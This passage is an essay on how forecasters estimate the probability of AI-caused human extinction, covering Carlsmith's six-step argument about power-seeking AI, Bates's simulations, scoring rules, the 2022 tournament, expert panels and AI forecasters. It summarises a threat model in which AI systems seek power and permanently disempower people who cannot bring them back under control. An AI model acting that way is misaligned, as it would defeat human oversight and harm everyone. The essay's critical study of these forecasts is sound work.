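A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a chance of extinction of about 0.01% per century. But *Homo sapiens* once shared the planet with Neanderthals and several other human species, all of which are now extinct. A forecaster who thinks a superintelligence would be to us as we were to them might start near 100%. The farming and industrial revolutions were both upheavals, and neither caused human extinction. Under Laplace's rule, an old formula for small samples, something that has not happened in n trials has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. That gives 25% for the next upheaval, almost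 entirely because there are only two cases. If history contains 10,000 deadly accidents, none of which killed everyone, the same rule gives about 0.01% for the next one. These probabilities measure different things, since one is per century and the others are per upheaval or per accident.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that none of these classes provides any evidence about whether people can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. They accept that this problem differs from ordinary forecasting only in degree. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, but forecasters could class it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction by AI is far more unusual than events of that kind.

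A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus answered critics by pointing to other dangers that have no good reference class, such as nuclear escalation. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and James Acton, who studies nuclear policy, compares forecasting their next use to predicting the 2024 US presidential election from the results of elections before 1804. People make such forecasts anyway, partly because it is useful to ask how the odds would change if, say, Ukraine tried to retake Crimea. That is a good reason to attempt a forecast, but not a reason for others to believe the resulting probability.

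### Small asteroids and small attacks

Narayanan and Kapoor accept estimates of the risk that an asteroid will end civilisation. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to larger impacts that nobody has witnessed. Researchers estimate how large an impact would be catastrophic by using nuclear test data and physics to calculate how much dust would darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide.

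Extrapolation is much less trustworthy without the physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal extrapolates from a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Deaths per attack follow a power law, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic graph. Extending the line to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism will cause human extinction in the next 50 years.

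titotal advises against taking this figure seriously. The data cover about three powers of ten, and the extension adds seven more. Over that distance, changing the slope by 0.5 multiplies or divides the answer by about 3,000, and the slope had varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period of the study. Terrorists may also acquire new weapons, whereas asteroids stay much the same.

Forecasters have hardly any small AI events to extrapolate from. titotal notes that AI has caused too few deaths to show a trend, and that any trend would describe present systems rather than the future ones people fear. Tetlock's project on billion-pound AI losses might one day provide more data points, but a forecaster would still have to explain why a trend based on events like a failed billing system should extend to a superintelligence.

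### Carlsmith's six steps

A good enough theory can produce a probability without any record of similar events. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, Sherlock Holmes works out that a thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them, and puts the chance of catching him at exactly two in three. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far shakier than anything in the asteroid models. The assumption also concerns only whether such AI will arrive, not whether people could control it.

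The best-known attempt to calculate the whole risk breaks it into steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that power-seeking AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The systems it considers outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or hacking. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what power could do for them. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

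| Step | Probability | Why it might not happen |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Progress may be too slow |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | More specialised systems may do the work |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of the tendency to seek power |
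| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | People may have learned from smaller failures |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | People may still bring them under control |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The systems might create a good future |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the steps.

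Theory justifies only the multiplication here, and every number being multiplied is a judgement. Carlsmith calls the numbers subjective and unstable, and says his overall estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Small disagreements about each step can produce a large one about the final probability. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the product to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Ten points matter more when a probability is low. Adding them to one of the 40% steps raises the product by a quarter, compared with an eighth for the 80% step. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each step, he got results from about 1% to about 40%.

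In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without saying in the revised text which steps had changed. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about a seventh would be enough. Doubling only the 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems would also be enough, but it would reflect a very different change of mind. Someone who has watched companies race to build AI agents might treat the first two steps as certain, which would bring the estimate to 9.9% without any more pessimism about safety.

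### How multiplication misleads

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, or about 1.6% for all six. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate was far too low. titotal thinks Silver probably didn't account for the connections between stages.

For example, suppose Silver had thought there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate and a 90% chance that he was a weak one. A strong candidate would have a 95% chance of surviving each stage, and a weak one 45%. Trump's chance of surviving the first stage would still be 50%. But each stage he survived would make it more likely that he was strong, so his chance of surviving all the stages would be about 8%, five times as high as Silver's calculation implied.

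Carlsmith warns of the same danger. His probabilities are conditional, so they should already account for connections between the steps, but people may fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier steps had happened. They may also be reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so each extra step lowers the product. The catastrophe could also happen in a way that doesn't involve every step. All of these would make the estimate too low.

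However, someone who judges the whole outcome at once can easily overlook how many separate things it requires. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, observes that breaking the question into steps, as Carlsmith does, tends to give lower estimates. Sempere thinks one explanation to consider, besides a flaw in the method, is that the catastrophe may really require several steps, since an AI that caused a great disaster would not necessarily go on to kill everyone.

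The choice of steps can also push the result up. If survival requires six things to go right, and each has a probability of 80%, the chance of survival is 26%. Doom is then likely even though none of the six looks especially worrying. Carlsmith tried restating his argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe, and also with three steps instead of six (65% × 35% × 20%), and still got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

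Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, doubt that a single multiplication can represent the danger, and they decline to estimate a probability. They distinguish several routes to catastrophe, including misaligned systems, human misuse, organisational failure and competition between developers. Each step on a route needs its own argument. Blocking one essential step makes that route safer, but other routes may remain open. Carlsmith's figure covers only part of the danger, because he deliberately left out catastrophes in which AI does not seek power.

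### Bates's 5,000 forecasts

Carlsmith's main calculation uses one number for each step. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) uses the whole spread of numbers that people give. The essay was an entry in a contest held by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if someone invents AGI.

Bates surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's steps but assuming that someone invents AGI. Multiplying their average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked a random respondent's answer to each question and multiplied the answers. About half the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher.

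The results bunch at the low end because one very low answer ruins a product and no high answer can rescue it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves the product where it was. Bates summarised the 5,000 results with their geometric mean, a kind of average that extreme values affect less, and got 1.6%. (Strictly, this was the geometric mean of the odds, converted back into a probability.)

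Bates borrowed the method from a paper about why we see no aliens, where it fits better. The average number of alien civilisations could be enormous even if there are probably none, because a few possible universes with very many civilisations would raise the average. But when the quantity is itself a probability, the ordinary average matches how often the event would happen. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Out of 1,000 such situations, about 250 would end in catastrophe, so the forecaster's credence should be 25%. The geometric mean of the odds would give only 9%.

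The simulations could not have lowered the ordinary average by much. When the answers to different questions are drawn independently, the average of their products equals the product of their averages, apart from random variation. Bates reports that the ordinary average was close to the Future Fund's 15%. The 1.6% therefore comes from choosing a different summary statistic, and it is a poor guide to what odds to accept.

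Bates cared more about the spread than about either average. If we are probably in a fairly safe world but might be in a terrible one, it is valuable to find out which one we are in. Bates found that the best single clue would be whether people could contain a misbehaving system.

Even the spread depends on drawing the answer to each step separately, which can combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about containment. Suppose one person gives each of two steps a 90% probability and another gives each 10%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%, but drawing the answers separately lowers the average to 25%. This may partly explain why Bates's respondents gave a higher average, 23.2%, when asked directly for the overall risk.

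### What judgement can supply

Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates that rest on judgement alone "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that forecasters who use judgement still need past cases or a theory, but don't have to explain how they used them. They think a good forecasting record can't make up for the missing explanation, because nobody can measure skill at predicting events this rare.

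Bayesians, who treat probability as degree of belief, traditionally answer such doubts by saying that nobody can avoid judgement. Carlsmith makes a version of this argument when he says that people who care about the future and try to influence it will often express "bets" about it through their actions, even if they never state a forecast. Suppose a government can pay £10 billion for a safeguard that would prevent a loss of £1 trillion. It acts as though the chance of the loss were above 1% if it pays and below 1% if it refuses.

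This is true, but the decision shows only whether the government puts the risk above or below 1%, and only if it weighs costs against probabilities in the usual way. A government that pays could believe the risk is 2% or 60%. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that the Bayesian framework requires only that credences be consistent. That requirement doesn't narrow the estimate either, because a person can be as consistent at one in a million as at 90%.

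Ignorance also doesn't justify a middling number. titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows little about supervolcanoes and, to avoid seeming overconfident, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The best scientific estimate is about 0.007%.

The reply from Metaculus offers a more modest defence, that numbers help people understand each other's views and their own. "Very unlikely" means different things to different listeners, but two people who give numbers can find out how much they disagree and what news would change each of their minds.

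Stating probabilities as numbers also lets us catch contradictions that we would miss if someone just called a risk "negligible". Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million, but says they would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-aided cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. If they think such an attack has a 1% chance of happening, they should put the risk of extinction at no less than 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times their original estimate.

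Changes in a forecast can also be informative. On Metaculus, the forecasters' combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". But the Metaculus forecasters could watch troops gather at the border, and they found out within months whether Russia would invade. A rise in someone's p(doom) is harder to interpret, because it may reflect news about AI or only a conversation with a worried colleague.

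Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this. They object to governments using forecasts of AI catastrophe to justify costly restrictions, and their objection is as much about political legitimacy as about probability. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, and think the forecasts may help companies.

But their scepticism also applies to some of their own claims. They write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In a comment at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter where the essay first appeared, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so hard to estimate. He added that the same uncertainty is also a reason not to be confident that restrictions are right.

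Englander has a strong point about the word "unnecessary", which seems to assume that the risk is low. The claim that restrictions would increase the risk is easier to defend, because we can know whether something raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. A smoke alarm, for example, makes a house safer whatever the chance of a fire. But showing that restrictions on AI would increase the risk takes evidence, and there are few past cases to draw on for that question too. Confident low figures such as Huang's zero also need support, although his is easier to defend than most because it covers only the years to 2030.

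### Ranges instead of numbers

If the evidence doesn't support a single number, it may support a range. Philosophers who take this view call these ranges *imprecise probabilities*. Bradley's doctoral thesis, which defends them, defines them as sets of probability measures. A forecaster with an imprecise credence of 1% to 20% does not claim that any one figure in that range is right. The idea goes back at least to John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1921 that people cannot give a numerical probability to every argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

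A range can show how much evidence supports a forecast. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen 5,000 heads can say 50% with confidence. Someone who has been told only that another coin may be heavily weighted might also say 50%, for lack of a better estimate. A range of 10% to 90% would more honestly reflect how little the second person knows.

One traditional argument for exact probabilities uses the *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. Suppose a man would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if humanity survives the century, and also 60p for one worth £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell him both for £1.20 and pay back only £1. Bradley criticises using such arguments to show that exact probabilities are the only adequate way to represent uncertainty. One weakness is that they assume a person must name a single price at which they would either buy or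 sell. A forecaster with a range of 1% to 20% can avoid a guaranteed loss by buying a £1 ticket on catastrophe only for less than 1p, selling one only for more than 20p, and refusing to trade at any price in between.

The threshold for action often falls inside the forecast's range. If a safeguard is worth buying whenever the risk exceeds 5%, a range of 1% to 20% does not settle whether to buy it. The forecaster then needs another rule. A cautious rule would be to act on the highest figure, but the decision would then depend entirely on what may be the least well-supported figure in the range.

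New evidence may also narrow a range of probabilities less than one would hope. Suppose someone's range for a catastrophe is 1% to 20%, and researchers get a result that is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the range becomes 2.9% to 43%, and the odds at the top are still about 25 times the odds at the bottom. Someone whose range runs from 0 to 100% would learn nothing from any such result. Philosophers call a broader version of this difficulty the *inductive learning problem*, which Lyon (2017) re-examines by treating imprecise probabilities as vague credences.

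A range also needs a reason for each end. If Hinton has in mind a range above 1%, a reason for its lower end may be no easier to find than a reason for 10%. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% is probably a fairer report of his analysis than 5% alone, though either end would be right only if he had erred in the same direction at nearly every step.

### Whether anyone responds

Some forecasters who seem to disagree may have answered different questions. Bates points out that the Future Fund's 15% assumes the invention of AGI, while Carlsmith's 5% allows for the possibility that nobody builds such systems by 2070. Removing the first step of Carlsmith's estimate raises it to 7.9%, and removing the first two raises it to 9.9%. Removing both steps therefore closes up to half of the gap. Some of the rest may come from the deadline, since the Future Fund did not require the catastrophe to happen by 2070.

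A probability estimate may also depend on whether the forecaster expects people to respond to the danger. Carlsmith gave trillion-dollar damage only a 65% chance partly because he expected smaller failures first, from which people might learn. He gave the next step 40% partly because the world might still respond effectively after damage on that scale. If he had assumed that nobody would react, his estimate would have been higher.

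To see how large the effect could be, suppose two forecasters agree that the risk is 20% if governments and firms do no more than they do now, and 4% if they make a serious effort. They also agree that a serious effort is 90% likely. One reports the risk under present policies, which is 20%. The other reports the risk all things considered:

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%.

A newspaper could present them as opponents even though they agree about everything. The lower figure, 5.6%, is also easy to misuse. It is that low because it assumes an effort to reduce the risk, and an official who takes it as a reason to do nothing would remove that effort.

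Asteroid forecasters can avoid this by leaving people out of the calculation. They can estimate how often a large asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody intervenes, though titotal notes that they cannot reliably estimate whether we would manage to deflect it. Climate scientists can likewise describe a future without climate policy. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that AI has no such baseline. AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear what "no mitigation" would mean.

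A forecaster can say which policies they are assuming, much as Yudkowsky recommends, so the reader went too far in concluding that the probabilistic approach to AI risk is entirely useless. But people seldom state these assumptions when they give their p(doom). Hubinger's "more than 10%", for example, presumably allows for some chance that alignment research like his own will succeed. The figure alone doesn't show how large he thinks that chance is, or what he expects governments to do in the meantime.

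## What the records of forecasters show

Most people trust a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain without asking for a justification, because the forecaster has issued thousands of forecasts that anyone can check against the weather. A forecaster of AI catastrophe might earn the same trust, without a reference class or a theory, by having been right about other things. That would require a record that can be used to tell good judges of rare disasters from bad ones, and some reason to think that skill on ordinary questions carries over to questions about human extinction.

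### How to grade a probability

Forecasters are *calibrated* if events happen as often as their percentages imply. For example, it should rain on about 10% of the days when they forecast a 10% chance of rain. But in a town where it rains one day in ten, someone can be perfectly calibrated by forecasting a 10% chance every day, without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. Scoring rules also reward forecasters for making that distinction.

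The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score*, written here as a penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores:

| Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
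|---|---|---|
| It rains | (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 | −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 |
| It stays dry | (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 | −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 |

Both rules are *proper*, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely will expect a Brier score of 0.16 on average by saying so and 0.20 by claiming to be certain. The rules differ most on extreme forecasts. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it 0%, the Brier penalty is 1, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite, and no later success can make up for it.

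In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this asymmetry encourages forecasters to overstate the risk of catastrophe. They think a forecaster with a wide range of estimates will choose the higher end. But if the forecaster finds 1% and one in a million equally plausible, the best forecast is their average, about 0.5%. That is much nearer to 1% than to one in a million, but it doesn't exaggerate the risk, because it matches how often such events would happen.

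### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about *tail risks*, the risks of rare events, is harder to answer. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the truth. G does too, except that G reports 1% for any event less likely than that, even one with a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates tail risks.

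The numbers are so large because G's fault costs very little. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and overstating those events adds an average of about 0.000025 per forecast to G's logarithmic penalty. Luck moves a single score by about 0.5, which is 20,000 times as much, and the number of forecasts required grows with the square of that ratio. (Narayanan and Kapoor's rough calculation leaves out constant factors. Including them makes the totals about two billion and two trillion.)

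However, F and G forecast different sets of events, so most of this luck comes from one of them having had easier questions. A tournament can give both of them the same questions, so that their scores differ only on the 1% of questions where their answers differ. If G's floor is ε, the number of questions needed falls to about 11/ε² with the logarithmic score and 8/ε² with the Brier score. For a floor of 1%, that is roughly 110,000 and 80,000. Of the 110,000 questions, about 1,100 would concern events with a chance below 1%. F would expect five or six of those events to happen and G would expect eleven, and the comparison depends entirely on that difference.

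A gross overestimate is easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call overestimation undetectable.

But no realistic record can check a forecast of one in a million. With a floor at that level, the same formula gives about 11 trillion questions, or 11 million if all of them concerned events at least that rare. The questions would also need answers soon and would need to resemble the question people care about. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe it, because the reference class problem applies to forecasters as well as events.

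### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the most elaborate attempt to use forecasting records to estimate the risk of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, with Tetlock among the organisers. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together 89 experts on the various dangers and 80 *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusual accuracy over short periods. They worked through four stages of forecasting and debate. The organisers offered money for improving other people's forecasts, so participants had a reason to write persuasively as well as to be right.

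The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts of extinction by that date, so they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. Researchers have found that it works as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. The method rests on the assumptions that more effort brings people closer to the truth and that the truth is their best guide to one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either assumption holds for AI. They add that, now that the tournament's results are public, the easiest way to predict what the next group of forecasters will say is to start from the published medians.

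The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Only a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more.

The debate hardly narrowed the gap, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Part of the gap may come from who took part, since 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Among members of the public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% under one wording of the question and one in 15 million under another.

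For a follow-up study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply. The "concerned" group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The "sceptical" group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, and the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 170 even though both groups had considered the same arguments, so at least one group must be far from the right figure.

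Researchers have also looked for questions that could change such people's minds sooner. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers ought to change a person's view of the risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much they would learn from each answer. By their estimates, the questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. The result is promising, but it comes from very few people and measures only how much they expect to change their minds.

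### The first answers

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters had been almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations and could easily have been due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters could not beat simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that existing trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

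The forecasters did worst on AI. Three of the questions were about scores on standard tests of language models, and a fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
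| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of these four outcomes favours the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of only two to four. Multiplying the probabilities would give about 65 to 1 if the outcomes were independent, but all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they are little stronger as evidence than any one of them.

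The experts' advantage on AI may also come partly from a general faith in technology. They also expected faster progress on climate technology than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

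The Institute compared forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions with their views on existential risk, to find out whose long-range forecasts to believe. The correlations were all close to zero. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because 38 questions, few of them about AI, do not distinguish skilled forecasters from lucky ones very well. Still, the tournament's record gives no reason to prefer either estimate, 0.38% or 3%, over the other. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

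The superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, which suggests that their risk estimates were also too low, because an AI system can't cause deaths before it is built. The size of that error depends on how strongly the speed of progress affects the risk, and the Institute has since asked another group about this.

### The expert panel of 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of a panel, known as LEAP, made up of computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth survey, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panellists were asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed over a tenth of the world's population within five years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). They gave separate answers for slow progress, in which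 AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| LEAP experts, with no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

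The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. If the superforecasters of 2022 assumed slow progress, and the same multiple applied to them, correcting that assumption would raise their estimate from 0.38% to about 1.9%, still below the AI experts' 3%. The comparison is rough, because the 2022 question was about extinction and different people answered it, but it suggests that the groups disagree about more than the pace of AI.

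LEAP's superforecasters take some risks from AI seriously. They gave a median 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. The most commonly expected causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

The size of the event being forecast affects the result at least as much as the choice of panel. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. MIT's experts used a lower threshold for catastrophe, so both results could be right. Neither number is a p(doom), since humanity could recover from a catastrophe of either size.

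Even careful organisers can misreport forecasts. An earlier LEAP report presented figures for different speeds of AI progress as the panel's probabilities, but the survey had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later say that each description fitted best. The Institute corrected the wording after critics noticed the error.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread when forecasters don't know whether the condition already holds. In a study of epidemics that people might cause with the help of AI, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. But the experts underestimated what models could already do. An expert who would raise the estimate to 1.5% once a model passed some test would keep reporting 0.3% if they didn't know that one had passed.

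### Forecasts by machines

On 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon's resignation, the Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the method. AIRO reports the median forecast of the four models that score highest on a general index of AI capability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

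The models forecast a 0.01% chance within a year of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, rising to 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Their 2050 figure is three times that of LEAP's experts. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (Astra).

A fivefold range is narrow compared with the 170-fold gap in the follow-up to the tournament, but it may be weak evidence of accuracy. The four models come from two companies and presumably learned from much of the same text, including published forecasts of AI catastrophe. If so, AIRO's median may partly summarize what people have already written. AIRO still has practical advantages, since models can answer the same long list of questions every week, and a sudden change in their answers might alert people to something in the news.

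AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI progressed faster than expected. When each model assumed that the capability index in six months would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. One reason to doubt this figure is that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The Institute's experts also said that a model prompted to assume fast AI progress raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow.

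### What parity shows

The Forecasting Research Institute defends its use of AI forecasters partly by pointing to their record. In July 2026 it published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is an ongoing test. Some of its questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices, while others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and may concern one-off events. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

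On the overall ranking, the Institute could not tell Cassi's accuracy apart from the superforecasters'. If the two were equally accurate, a difference as large as the one it measured would turn up by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results do not show that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, especially those from xAI and Google DeepMind.

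The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has estimated statistically how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasts, but the Institute itself warns that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and it planned to test humans again in autumn 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviewed claims of this kind and found none that ruled out both statistical noise and leakage, in which a system comes across the answer while searching for evidence.

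Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found a different weakness in the market questions, which is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price. By 11 August 2026, 442 forecasters had scored worse than that price and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so. A program that copied the price would therefore have outscored nearly every competitor, so doing well on these questions is not strong evidence of independent judgement.

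Other results make it more plausible that AI can match human forecasters on short-range questions. On 5 September 2026 an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs took second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions all resolved by September, so the comparison didn't rely on extrapolating from human performance in 2024.

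Machines have equalled a forecasting skill that researchers have measured over months. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The year 2100 is about 90 times as far away as 300 days.

AI forecasters that have learned to reason like superforecasters have a good record on most subjects, but they may also share the superforecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of that year. Some experts see nothing strange in this, because the misses all come from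 the same trend and so may amount to one piece of bad luck, after which the usual methods will work again. Others suspect that starting from past frequencies, which serves superforecasters well elsewhere, fails for AI.

### What researchers say when asked

Surveys of AI researchers produce higher figures than most forecasting panels. The best known are the ones Katja Grace led for the research group AI Impacts in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

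The latest results were published in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, long before the break-in at Hugging Face. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial site, reports that the median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only slightly, to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them change their answers. About half gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%. Hanania, a political commentator, notes that a quarter gave 1% or less and concludes that "the field can't agree on anything".

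In the same survey, the wording of the question had a large effect on the answers. The researchers gave 2042 as the even-odds date for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for every occupation being automatable. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the dates are 56 years apart. The survey report doesn't identify the cause, but suggests that the different definitions and questions contributed. The 2023 survey showed the same pattern, with dates of 2047 and 2116. A researcher who gives both answers either has not noticed the conflict or sees a distinction that the questions don't state. In either case, it is unclear which date to use in a forecast of catastrophe.

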